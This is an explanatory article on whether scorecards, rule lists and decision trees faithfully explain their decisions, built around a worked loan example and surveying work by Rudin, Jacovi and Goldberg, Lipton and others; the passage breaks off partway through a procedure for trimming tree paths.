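# Do interpretable rule-based models give faithful explanations of their decisions?

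## What are scorecards, rule lists and decision trees, and what makes an explanation faithful?

Interpretable rule-based models are decision procedures that a person can read in full and carry out by hand. Lenders and hospitals use them to turn a few facts about a case into a score or a decision. Scorecards add up points, rule lists and rule sets apply if-then rules, and decision trees sort cases by one condition after another. Machine-learning researchers contrast these models with "black-box" models such as neural networks, whose workings nobody can read directly.

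Many researchers hold that such a model explains its own decisions because its whole procedure is visible. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) put this more cautiously in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, writing that the explanations are "likely to be more faithful" because the interpretability belongs to the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) are less willing to accept this view in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a widely cited opinion piece on language processing. They write that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise" and want readable models to face the same tests as any others. Who is right depends on what "faithful" means and what the explanation is supposed to be faithful to.

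### A loan scorecard

Suppose a lender decides on small loans from four yes-or-no facts about each applicant. These facts are the inputs. A scorecard gives points for each condition that the applicant meets:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| No missed payment | 40 |
| Low card use | 30 |
| Long credit history | 20 |
| Steady job | 10 |

The scorecard's output is the score, which is the sum of the points. The lender's cutoff is 60 points. The decision is yes if the score is 60 or more, and no otherwise.

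Applicant 1 has never missed a payment but uses credit cards heavily, has a short credit history and has no steady job. This applicant scores 40 points, 20 below the cutoff, so the lender refuses the loan. Applicant 2 meets all four conditions and gets the loan with a score of 100, 40 points above the cutoff.

Four yes-or-no inputs allow only sixteen kinds of applicant, so anyone can check the whole scorecard by hand. Seven of the sixteen score at least 60. Six of those seven have a clean payment record and either low card use, a long history or both. The seventh has missed a payment but meets the other three conditions, which add up to exactly 60.

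### The same loan as rules and as a tree

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides. This one reproduces the lender's policy:

1. If card use is low, the credit history is long and the job is steady, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has missed a payment, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if card use is low, approve.
4. Otherwise, if the credit history is long, approve.
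5. Otherwise, refuse.

A clerk starts at the top and stops at the first rule whose condition holds. Applicant 2 meets the condition of rule 1, so the clerk approves the loan. Applicant 1 meets none of the first four conditions, so the clerk reaches rule 5 and refuses. Each rule's meaning depends on the rules before it. Applying rule 3 alone would mean approving anyone with low card use, and it is safe only because rule 2 has already removed most people with a missed payment.

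The rules in a rule set have no order. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes a form in which a case gets a yes if it satisfies at least one rule and a no otherwise. For the loan, three rules are enough: (1) clean record and low card use, (2) clean record and long history, and (3) low card use, long history and steady job. Other rule sets contain rules for both verdicts and need a tie-break for cases where the rules disagree.

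A decision tree starts from one condition and branches on the answer:

- No missed payment
  - Low card use: approve
  - High card use
    - Long history: approve
    - Short history: refuse
- Missed payment
  - High card use: refuse
  - Low card use
    - Short history: refuse
    - Long history
      - Steady job: approve
      - No steady job: refuse

The clerk uses the decision tree by following the branches that match the applicant until they reach a verdict. Applicant 1's path goes from clean record to high card use to short history and ends in a refusal. Applicant 2's path has only two steps, clean record and low card use.

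The scorecard, the rule list, the rule set and the tree give the same decision for all sixteen kinds of applicant, but they reach it differently for Applicant 2. The scorecard adds up four numbers. The rule list uses card use, history and job, but not the payment record, while the tree uses the payment record and card use, but not the job. So the true answer to "why did Applicant 2 get the loan?" can depend on which of these models the lender uses.

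### How people make such models

A lender's staff or a panel of doctors can write a model like this by hand, from experience. They can also have a computer learn it from past cases, and Vidal and Ferry survey the methods that search for the best possible model instead of settling for a good one. For scorecards the standard example is SLIM, short for Supersparse Linear Integer Models. Let each past case $i$ have inputs $x_i$ and a known outcome $y_i$, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $w$ be the list of points, with the cutoff folded in as a constant. SLIM looks for whole-number points that minimise

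$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i\, w^\top x_i \le 0\,] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_0 + \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The sum is the share of past cases that the scorecard gets wrong. The term with $\lambda$ adds a penalty for every condition with nonzero points, which keeps the scorecard short. The last term is a tiny penalty on the size of the points, and it only breaks ties. For example, it would turn points of 40, 30, 20 and 10 with a cutoff of 60 into 4, 3, 2 and 1 with a cutoff of 6, which gives the same decisions. A later variant replaces the count of errors with a smoother measure of loss, so that a case's total points translate into a probability.

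For rule lists, an algorithm called CORELS finds an optimal ordering of a fixed set of candidate rules. It can handle hundreds of thousands of past cases but not many input features, because the number of possible rules grows too quickly as features are added. The usual method for building decision trees, CART, picks the best split at each step without looking ahead. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which searching over whole trees instead raised accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points, but they still judge a single tree rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks.

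They also stress that many models often reach almost the same accuracy on the same data while relying on different features. A learned scorecard may be one of many that the lender could have picked, and the reasons for a refusal would differ between them. A faithful explanation describes the model the lender uses.

In medicine, the APACHE III score has been used since 1991 to estimate the risk of death for patients in intensive care. A large current example in credit is the score of the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which came into use on 17 March 2026, according to the trade association BIIA. SCHUFA says the score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. For payment defaults, a person with none gets 264 points, while a person who has just settled one gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. The age of the oldest bank contract adds 0 to 69 points, with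 the maximum after twenty years.

### Three tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how a model or system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg use nearly the same definition (how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process), but point out that it leaves open what a reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. Three years later, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) still used this loose definition for want of a better one. These questions are hard to answer for a neural network, but the loan scorecard's procedure is written down, so we can break the definition into three things to check.

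The **computation test** checks whether an explanation describes the computation that produced the decision. "Applicant 1 got 40 points for a clean payment record and nothing else, 20 short of the cutoff" passes if the lender uses the scorecard. It fails if the lender uses the rule list, which doesn't add points. The true explanation would then be that none of the first four rules applied. Because the two models always agree, no number of observed decisions could show which explanation is true. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* raises this problem for language models, where existing tests look only at outputs and so measure whether those outputs are consistent with each other without examining the reasoning process.

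The **guarantee test** checks whether the stated inputs guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. "Approved because of a clean payment record" fails for Applicant 2, because Applicant 1 also has a clean record and was refused. "Approved because of a clean record and low card use" passes, since those two conditions alone earn 70 points. For Applicant 1's refusal, high card use and a short history are enough together, because the other two conditions can add at most 50 points. Neither is enough alone. Researchers call a set of conditions a sufficient reason if it passes the test but would fail if any condition were removed.

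The **change test** checks whether an explanation correctly predicts what happens when inputs change. If the lender tells Applicant 1 that a steady job would have made the difference, the prediction is false, because the total would be only 50. A long credit history would have made the difference, bringing the total to exactly 60. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns text descriptions of what happens inside language models, says that any check of an explanation must be able to refute it. The change test meets this requirement because one can change the inputs, run the model again and compare the result with the prediction.

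An explanation can pass one of these tests and do badly on another. It is true, as a report of the computation, that the payment record brought Applicant 2 more points than anything else. A reader would naturally infer that a missed payment would have sunk the application, and that is wrong, as the other three conditions still make 60. Or take the guarantee for Applicant 1, high card use and short history. It is correct, but it does not tell Applicant 1 whether both have to improve or only one. (One is enough.)

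### A formal version

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn part of this into numbers. A local explanation is one for a single decision. Let $f(x)$ be the decision for applicant $x$, let $e(x)$ be the explanation that $x$ receives, and draw another applicant $x'$ at random from the people who apply in practice. Consistency is the chance that $x'$ gets the same decision as $x$, given that both receive the same explanation:

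$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big).$$

Sufficiency is the chance of the same decision given only that the explanation is true of $x'$, whether or not anyone offers it to $x'$:

$$m^s(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ is true of } x'\big).$$

Averaging over all applicants gives the global version of each measure.

The loan example shows how consistency and sufficiency can differ. Suppose the sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common. The lender tells every successful applicant with no missed payments "we approved you because you have no missed payments", and never uses that phrase in a refusal. Consistency is then 1 for these applicants, since everyone given this explanation was approved. But eight kinds of applicant have no missed payments, and the lender approves only six of them, so sufficiency is 0.75. Applicant 1 belongs to one of the two kinds it refuses.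 People who hear only their own explanation can't tell that the lender refuses some applicants with no missed payments.

Both measures depend on who applies. If most applicants with a clean record are young people with heavy card use and short histories, and only one in five gets the loan, the sufficiency of the same phrase falls to 0.2 even though the scorecard hasn't changed. Dasgupta and colleagues found this kind of shift when they split a census dataset into two populations with different shares of high earners. The most consistent of four explanation methods in one population was not the most consistent in the other.

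A decision tree whose branches serve as its explanations scores 1 on both consistency and sufficiency, because all cases that reach the same leaf get the same verdict. Confirming this from outside the tree takes data. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, Dasgupta and colleagues needed 4,300 sampled cases before their estimate reached 0.9. They also trained a linear model, which resembles a scorecard in that it adds up a weight for each word, to tell positive from negative movie reviews. They explained each verdict by the word with the largest weight. These explanations scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency, against 0.37 and 0.48 for highlighting the first word. Some of the shortfall from 1 comes from the estimator, which counts an explanation that occurs only once as a failure. Highlighting the entire review therefore scored 0, although it is perfect by definition. But even when every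 weight is known, the word with the largest weight does not always determine the verdict, because the other words also count toward the total.

Sufficiency is a graded form of the guarantee test. An explanation can score 1 on both measures and still fail the computation test. This happens if someone explains the scorecard's decisions by paths through the loan tree, since the scorecard has no paths. A perfect sufficiency score doesn't settle the change test either, because it shows which inputs can vary without affecting the decision, but not which changes would reverse it.

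### Accuracy, plausibility and fidelity

Accuracy is about whether the output is right. If Applicant 1 would have repaid the loan in full, the refusal was a mistake, but "40 points, 20 short of the cutoff" is still a faithful explanation of it. Jacovi and Goldberg want correct answers kept out of faithfulness tests because one should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation can also be plausible and objectively correct but unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. For example, it may well be true that people with steady jobs repay their loans, but that is not why the loan tree approved Applicant 2.

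An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). In an earlier paper, they use the example of an imaginary system to show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

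Fidelity is the easiest property to confuse with faithfulness. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate another model and offered as its explanation. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models give the same output. As a surrogate for the loan scorecard, the loan tree has a fidelity of 100 percent, but it misdescribes the scorecard's arithmetic. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of fidelity as a test of faithfulness to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The loan models are a small counterexample to that assumption. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate "faithful" when it matches the original on every input, which is perfect fidelity but does not show that the surrogate passes the computation test.

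Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that an explanation can ever be strictly faithful. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree, because an explanation approximates the model, loses information, and must therefore be wrong for some inputs. This argument seems right for explanations of neural networks, but it does not apply to a scorecard printed in full next to an applicant's points, which shows the exact calculation. It does apply once someone shortens that calculation to a phrase.

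### Faithful to what?

A lender's refusal letter typically gives only a few short factors, known as reason codes, such as "short credit history". These reasons given to a person differ from the written model, which is the formula, rules or tree as documented (here, the table of points and the cutoff). Both differ from the deployed system, which is everything that produces the real decision: the data, the code, the written model, any rules on top of it, the staff who can overrule it, and later changes to all of these.

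An explanation can be faithful to one of these and not to another. Suppose the lender's software also refuses anyone whose address it cannot confirm, and it refuses Applicant 2, who has just moved. "100 points, 40 above the cutoff" is faithful to the written model, but the explanation for the refusal is "We could not confirm your address", even though no version of the scorecard includes addresses.

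SCHUFA's score shows the same gap on a large scale. Anyone can add up the points for the twelve criteria, and SCHUFA calls the result the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. But if a person has an unpaid default, SCHUFA calculates no score and reports the default to the company that asks. Banks also consider more than the score. According to SCHUFA, only around 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores have moved to the new one so far, and the transition period runs to the end of 2028.

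*Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. They found that SCHUFA also sells a separate mortgage score, which lenders query about 300 times a week, and lets some large customers draw additional data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replies that it never promised to offer only one score. Even if that is true, someone who was refused a mortgage because of the separate score can add up all twelve criteria correctly and get a faithful explanation of a number that the bank did not use.

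## Why would a readable model need no separate explanation?

We assume for now that a lender uses exactly the model it has published, with no hidden extra rules. The best-known argument that a readable model needs no separate explanation comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her argument holds up well as a claim about what the model computes, but it is weaker as a claim about what people learn from reading the model. It also does not settle whether the model's reasons are good.

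### Rudin's argument

Researchers usually explain a black box with a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate it. Rudin's case against this practice has four premises:

- If the surrogate always matched what the black box computes, it would be the same model. One could use it alone and drop the black box.
- If the surrogate sometimes differs, it is wrong in those cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and people who don't know when it is wrong can't trust it.
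- A readable model is its own explanation, so there is no surrogate that could disagree with it.
- A readable model is often as accurate as a black box.

She concludes that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

The loan tree matches the loan scorecard on every decision, so the lender could replace the scorecard with the tree. In that sense, a perfect imitation makes the original unnecessary, even though the tree misdescribes the scorecard's arithmetic.

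The 90 percent example proves less than it seems to. Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on the case at hand and withhold the explanation if they don't. An explanation also doesn't have to predict every case. "A clean record and low card use guarantee approval" is true of the loan scorecard, even though a lender couldn't decide every application with that statement alone. But someone has to confirm that such a statement holds for all possible inputs, which takes a moment for a scorecard with four conditions and may be infeasible for a black box such as a large neural network.

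Rudin has a stronger point, which is that two models can agree on nearly every case while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that the fitted model could not show this. Age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS may use only those. With a published scorecard or rule list this dispute would not arise, because anyone could look up whether race is an input. (Rudin adds that COMPAS might well be readable if its owner published it.)

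Of the four premises, the one about accuracy depends most on evidence. Rudin applies it mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of ages, debts and payment records, though she thinks that even image-recognition models can become partly readable without losing accuracy. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a project on power-grid failures in New York City, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, while reading the models and correcting the data improved performance significantly.

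Newer results are a little less favourable. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five kinds of model with default settings on 24 datasets. Logistic regression, a linear model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, averaged 79.2 percent accuracy. Four methods that combine many decision trees averaged 81.8 to 82.7 percent. Careful data preparation might close this gap, as Rudin would expect, but it may not always do so.

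### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO gave researchers data on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines and asked for an explainable model to predict who would default. Default meant falling at least 90 days behind on payments at some point within two years. Rudin's group submitted a readable model, which *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes as a "two-layer additive risk model".

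It works like a scorecard made of smaller scorecards. The 23 inputs fall into ten groups, or subscales, with one to four inputs each. Within a subscale, each input earns risk points at certain thresholds. A fuller account of the model, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, gives the points for one input, an existing risk score on which higher values are safer:

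| Value of the existing score | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 0.782 |
| Below 71 | 0.748 |
| Below 76 | 0.595 |
| Below 81 | 0.768 |
| Any known value | −1.094 |

An applicant with a value of 33 meets all five conditions and gets 1.799 points. An applicant with a value of 78 meets only the last two and gets −0.326. Because the points for the thresholds can't be negative, a better score never raises the predicted risk.

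Let $f_p(x_p)$ be the points for input $p$. Each subscale $k$ turns its total into a risk between 0 and 1, and the model then combines the ten risks with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$:

$$r_k(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{p \in \text{subscale } k} f_p(x_p)\Big), \qquad \Pr(\text{default}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\, r_k(x)\Big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability.

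Chen and colleagues compared the two-layer model with common machine-learning methods and found no loss of accuracy, averaged over five random splits of the data. FICO gave the entry its Recognition Award. The comparison is good evidence for Rudin's premise about accuracy, at least for this kind of data.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless built an interactive display of the full calculation and added three simpler kinds of explanation: the factors that contribute most, similar past cases, and short rules that they call summary-explanations. One such rule covers all 700 people in the data whose existing risk score was at most 63 and whose revolving debt was at least 73 percent of their credit limit. The model predicted a high risk for all of them.

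To find a rule for an applicant, the algorithm searches the conditions that the applicant meets for the smallest set that excludes every past case with the opposite prediction. The rules had 2.9 conditions on average, and each took less than seven seconds to find. For 9.7 percent of applicants, the rule applied to fewer than ten past cases. Allowing up to two extra conditions and choosing the rule that covered the most past cases cut that share to 0.2 percent, but raised the average length to 4.4 conditions.

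A summary-explanation holds for every past case but is not guaranteed to hold for every possible one. Suppose nobody with a clean record, high card use and a short history had ever applied to our lender. The algorithm could then report that the scorecard approves everyone with a clean record, and Applicant 1 would be the first exception. Chen and colleagues state that the rules "do not explain the global model's computations". So the showcase example of a model that needs no separate explanation came with several separate explanations. Anyone with the model can check these summaries against the calculation they summarise, which is an advantage over a black box.

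### Can a person follow the whole model?

Rudin's argument assumes that people can read the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that this depends on the model's size, and that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". A compact neural network may be easier to work through than an unwieldy rule list, a very deep decision tree, or a linear model with too many inputs.

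Rudin would accept much of this. She cites the estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two, and complains that common tree-building methods may use 200 conditions where five would do. Even the FICO model, with ten subscales, is slightly above that range.

Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to decide one case. A balanced tree with 2,048 leaves contains 2,047 questions, but each applicant answers only eleven of them. Rudin makes the same point in defence of large logical models, whose individual explanations can still be small. Linear models have no such shortcut, since every input with a nonzero value enters the total.

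A second kind of transparency, which Lipton calls decomposability, requires each part of the model to make sense on its own. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a recent benchmark, still uses this category, and counts some computationally complex models as decomposable because one can plot each input's effect separately. But Lipton warns that people can easily misunderstand even a part that is easy to read. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

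A large model can still be faithful. A printout of 10,000 weights passes the computation test just as our four-line scorecard does. But almost nobody could use the printout without a summary, and the summary would be a separate explanation that can be wrong.

### A test for explainability

Most claims that a model is explainable rest on intuition. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test instead. They represent a model as a graph in which data flow from inputs through calculations to the output. The model is inherently explainable if someone can supply verified claims about every part and every way the parts combine, along with a top-level claim that covers the whole path from inputs to output. The evidence can be a derivation or an experiment, but the intended audience has to understand the claims and accept the evidence. Merry and colleagues present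 this as a sufficient condition, so a model that fails the test may still be explainable another way.

The loan scorecard easily passes this test. Four claims describe its parts (for example, "a clean record adds 40 points"), a fifth is that the points are added together, and a sixth is that the lender approves applicants with totals of 60 or more.

Writing a claim about each weight is easy even for a regression with 10,000 inputs. It is harder to write a useful claim about how the inputs combine. "All 10,000 features combine additively" is true, but Merry and colleagues call it "explanatorily vacuous" because most audiences learn nothing from it except that the model is linear. Sorting the inputs into meaningful groups might help, if such groups exist.

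Merry and colleagues treat decision trees more leniently, and it is not clear why. For a tree, they ask for one claim per path and one claim that exactly one path applies to any case. That last claim is also true of a tree with 2,048 leaves, but it gives little sense of the whole tree. Their criterion makes Lipton's objection more precise, but how large is too large still depends on the audience, and they acknowledge that they don't know where the upper limit lies.

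Their worked example is PREDICT, a model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next five years. It comes from the records of 401,752 patients, and has 12 inputs and 3 interaction terms, which let the effect of one input depend on another. For a patient with weighted total $\eta(x)$, the risk is

$$\text{Risk}_5(x) = 1 - S_0^{\exp(\eta(x))},$$

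where $S_0$ is the five-year chance of staying free of the disease for a reference patient, 0.9832 for women and 0.9748 for men. Merry and colleagues wrote 12 claims about the inputs, 4 about groups of inputs (demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and other illnesses, and treatments) and 1 about the whole. Generative AI tools drafted the claims, and the authors then checked them by hand against the original publications. The intended readers are academics who know predictive models, not patients.

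At least two of the checked claims don't match the numbers printed beneath them. One claim is that former smokers have a 15 to 25 percent higher risk than people who never smoked, but the figures below it give 9 percent for women and 8 percent for men. Another is that diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40 and multiplies it by about 1.4 at age 70, but the printed coefficients give about 2.5 for women and 2.2 for men at 40, and about 1.3 and 1.2 at 70. For example, the average woman in the data was 56.1 years old, so the factor for a woman of 40 is $\exp(0.544 + 0.0223 \times 16.1) \approx 2.5$.

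PREDICT can still meet the criterion, because correct claims are easy to write. But the errors support Rudin's preference for the model over descriptions of it, since they occurred in sentences about a formula that was itself readable. A reader can find them because the coefficients appear next to the claims.

### What readers take from a readable model

Even a small, fully visible model helps only if people read it correctly. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, 79 percent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease, either a logistic regression that used seven health measurements or a decision tree that used three of those seven.

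All the explanations were faithful, and there were four types:

- the model itself, as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of weights
- a bar chart of how important each input is to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changes as two inputs vary
- a sentence describing a small change that would alter the prediction.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one of the statements was true or false, but not the other.

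When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85 percent of answers were correct with the map, 68 percent with the bar chart, 53 percent with the sentence and 50 percent with the model itself. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be correct 33 percent of the time. So the model itself, which in Rudin's view needs no further explanation, was the hardest of the four to understand.

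People did even worse at recognizing when an explanation didn't give enough information to judge a statement. The bar chart, for instance, shows that a measurement matters but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk. People did best on such statements with the sentence about a small change, but even then only 39 percent of answers were correct. Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart or from the model itself were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't.

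The result on open statements is less certain for the model itself. Xuan and colleagues treat the combined impact of inputs as something the model doesn't specify, but a patient reader could work out much of it from a complete equation or tree. The 50 percent figure for settled statements is more reliable, but it comes from lay people who spent about 13 minutes on the whole survey. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day would presumably do better.

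Another hope is that people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York City flats with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw its weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. All groups saw the same predictions for nearly all flats, so differences in their behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

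As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though following the predictions would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overestimated the price of a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, adding $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone. More surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who were warned that the layout was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that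 the numbers on the screen distracted people from the flat itself.

The experiments tested lay users with one linear model. They did not include trees or rule lists, and the effect may be smaller for professionals who know the subject. The set-up also favours Rudin. The researchers could design the odd flats because they had read the weights and seen that the model would overvalue bathrooms, so a readable model did help people who were looking for a flaw to find one.

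### From the model to the world

Even a reader who understands a model perfectly has learned only how the model works. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they received more aggressive treatment. "Lower risk because of asthma" would be a faithful explanation of the model's output, but a hospital that used it to decide who could wait for treatment would put those patients in danger.

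PREDICT similarly assigns a higher risk to patients on blood-pressure drugs, about 40 percent higher for women and 34 percent higher for men, at average blood pressure and with all else equal. Merry and colleagues explain that doctors prescribe these drugs to people who are already at higher risk, so the weight doesn't mean that the drugs do harm. They accept that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong", since their criterion only requires the claims to be true of the model.

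Equally accurate models can also give different reasons for the same decision, as the loan scorecard and the loan tree do for Applicant 2. Thackshanaramana tried to measure how common this is. The study used logistic regression and the four methods that combine many trees, and kept the cases in which all five models made the same prediction, about 68 percent on average. For each case, it ranked the inputs by their importance to each model's prediction, using SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. It then compared 93,510 pairs of rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

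| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs with a correlation below 0.5 | 35.4% |
| Mean correlation, two tree-based models | 0.676 |
| Mean correlation, tree-based and linear model | 0.415 |
| Pairs that differ on at least one of the top three inputs | 76.8% |
| Pairs with no top-three input in common | 8.0% |

In the COMPAS data, for example, a tree-based model ranked prior convictions first among the reasons for a high-risk prediction, while logistic regression ranked age first.

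A second experiment held the training data fixed. The mean correlation between a tree-based model and logistic regression was only 0.369, while the correlation between two tree-based models that differed only in their random seed was exactly 1. Thackshanaramana regards this as the central result because it seems to show that the type of model causes the disagreement. But a correlation of exactly 1 suggests that the seed changed nothing and that the study compared each model with a copy of itself.

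The numbers are only indirect evidence about scorecards and rule lists. The models were combinations of hundreds of trees, which nobody can read, and the reasons were SHAP values, not rules that the models followed. The models also agreed only on the selected cases, not on every possible input. Still, if a lender could just as well have chosen a model with a different reason for the same refusal, the applicant may reasonably give less weight to the lender's reason, even if it is faithful to the model.

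Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not, on its own, show what causes a phenomenon. Scientists often train a model on a phenomenon, explain the model, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. Two checks support this practice, one comparing the model's predictions with what actually happens and the other comparing the explanation with the model. Neither tests whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. To establish causes, scientists need other evidence, such as experiments or an independently supported theory. With such support, the explanation can at least suggest a hypothesis worth testing.

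Oh and Jin write about explanations added to opaque models, but their reasoning seems to apply to readable ones too. A scorecard is its own explanation, so the explanation is necessarily faithful to the model, but that doesn't make the scorecard describe the world any more accurately.

Defenders of readable models can reply that they claim only to explain the model. Rudin says that "explanation" in this debate means understanding how a model works, "as opposed to an explanation of how the world works". On this view, the asthma case and the disagreeing models don't count against faithfulness, because each explanation correctly describes its own model. These examples may even be a reason to prefer readable models, since a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk can ask why.

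The reply is correct, but it limits what an applicant can expect from a readable model. Applicant 1 can learn from the scorecard that a long credit history would have added 20 points and secured the loan. Checking whether people with long histories repay more often requires the lender's repayment records. It is harder to establish whether the long history causes them to repay, and even a perfect record of who repaid might not be enough.

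## Does the rule that fired state the reasons for the decision?

On a scorecard, every condition counts toward the total. In a tree or a rule list, a single path or rule settles the case, but it can include conditions that don't support the decision. If the lender quoted Applicant 1's path through the loan tree as its reasons, it would write, "We refused you because you have a clean payment record, high card use and a short credit history." The clerk did check all three conditions, but a clean payment record would not normally be a reason to refuse a loan.

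Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found such superfluous conditions in trees of nearly every kind they examined. They conclude that trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means short explanations. Their argument requires exact definitions of what counts as a reason.

### Sufficient reasons and flip sets

Let $f$ be the model and let $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ be the applicant's input values. A set $S$ of inputs guarantees the decision if every possible applicant $x$ who matches $v$ on those inputs gets the same decision:

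$$\forall x:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(x) = f(v).$$

This is the guarantee test in symbols, and a sufficient reason is a set that passes it with no input to spare. A set $C$ can reverse the decision if some applicant who differs from $v$ only on inputs in $C$ gets a different one:

$$\exists x:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin C\big) \text{ and } f(x) \neq f(v).$$

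A flip set is a set that can reverse the decision, but couldn't if we removed any of its inputs. For our two applicants, the complete lists are short:

| | Sufficient reasons | Flip sets |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 (refused) | card use + history | card use; history |
| Applicant 2 (approved) | record + card use; record + history; card use + history + job | record + card use; record + history; record + job; card use + history |

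Each sufficient reason shares at least one input with every flip set. Otherwise, we could reverse the decision by changing only the inputs in the flip set, leaving the sufficient reason unchanged, so it wouldn't be sufficient. Izza and colleagues take a stronger result from earlier work, that the sufficient reasons are exactly the sets that share an input with every flip set and would stop doing so if they lost any input. The same holds with the two terms swapped, so a computer can work out either list from the other.

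An input therefore appears in some sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some flip set. For Applicant 1, the payment record and the job appear in neither, so they played no part in the refusal in either sense.

Both definitions depend only on which applicants get which decision, not on how the model reaches it, so the table is the same for the loan scorecard, the rule list, the rule set and the tree.

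### Conditions that a tree path doesn't need

A simple procedure turns a tree path into a sufficient reason:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path.
2. Ignore one of them for the moment and go through the tree again. Follow every branch where the tree tests an ignored input or an input that was never on the path, and only the matching branch elsewhere.
3. If any route ends in a different verdict, restore the condition. Otherwise, drop it for good.
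4. Do the same for each of the other conditions.

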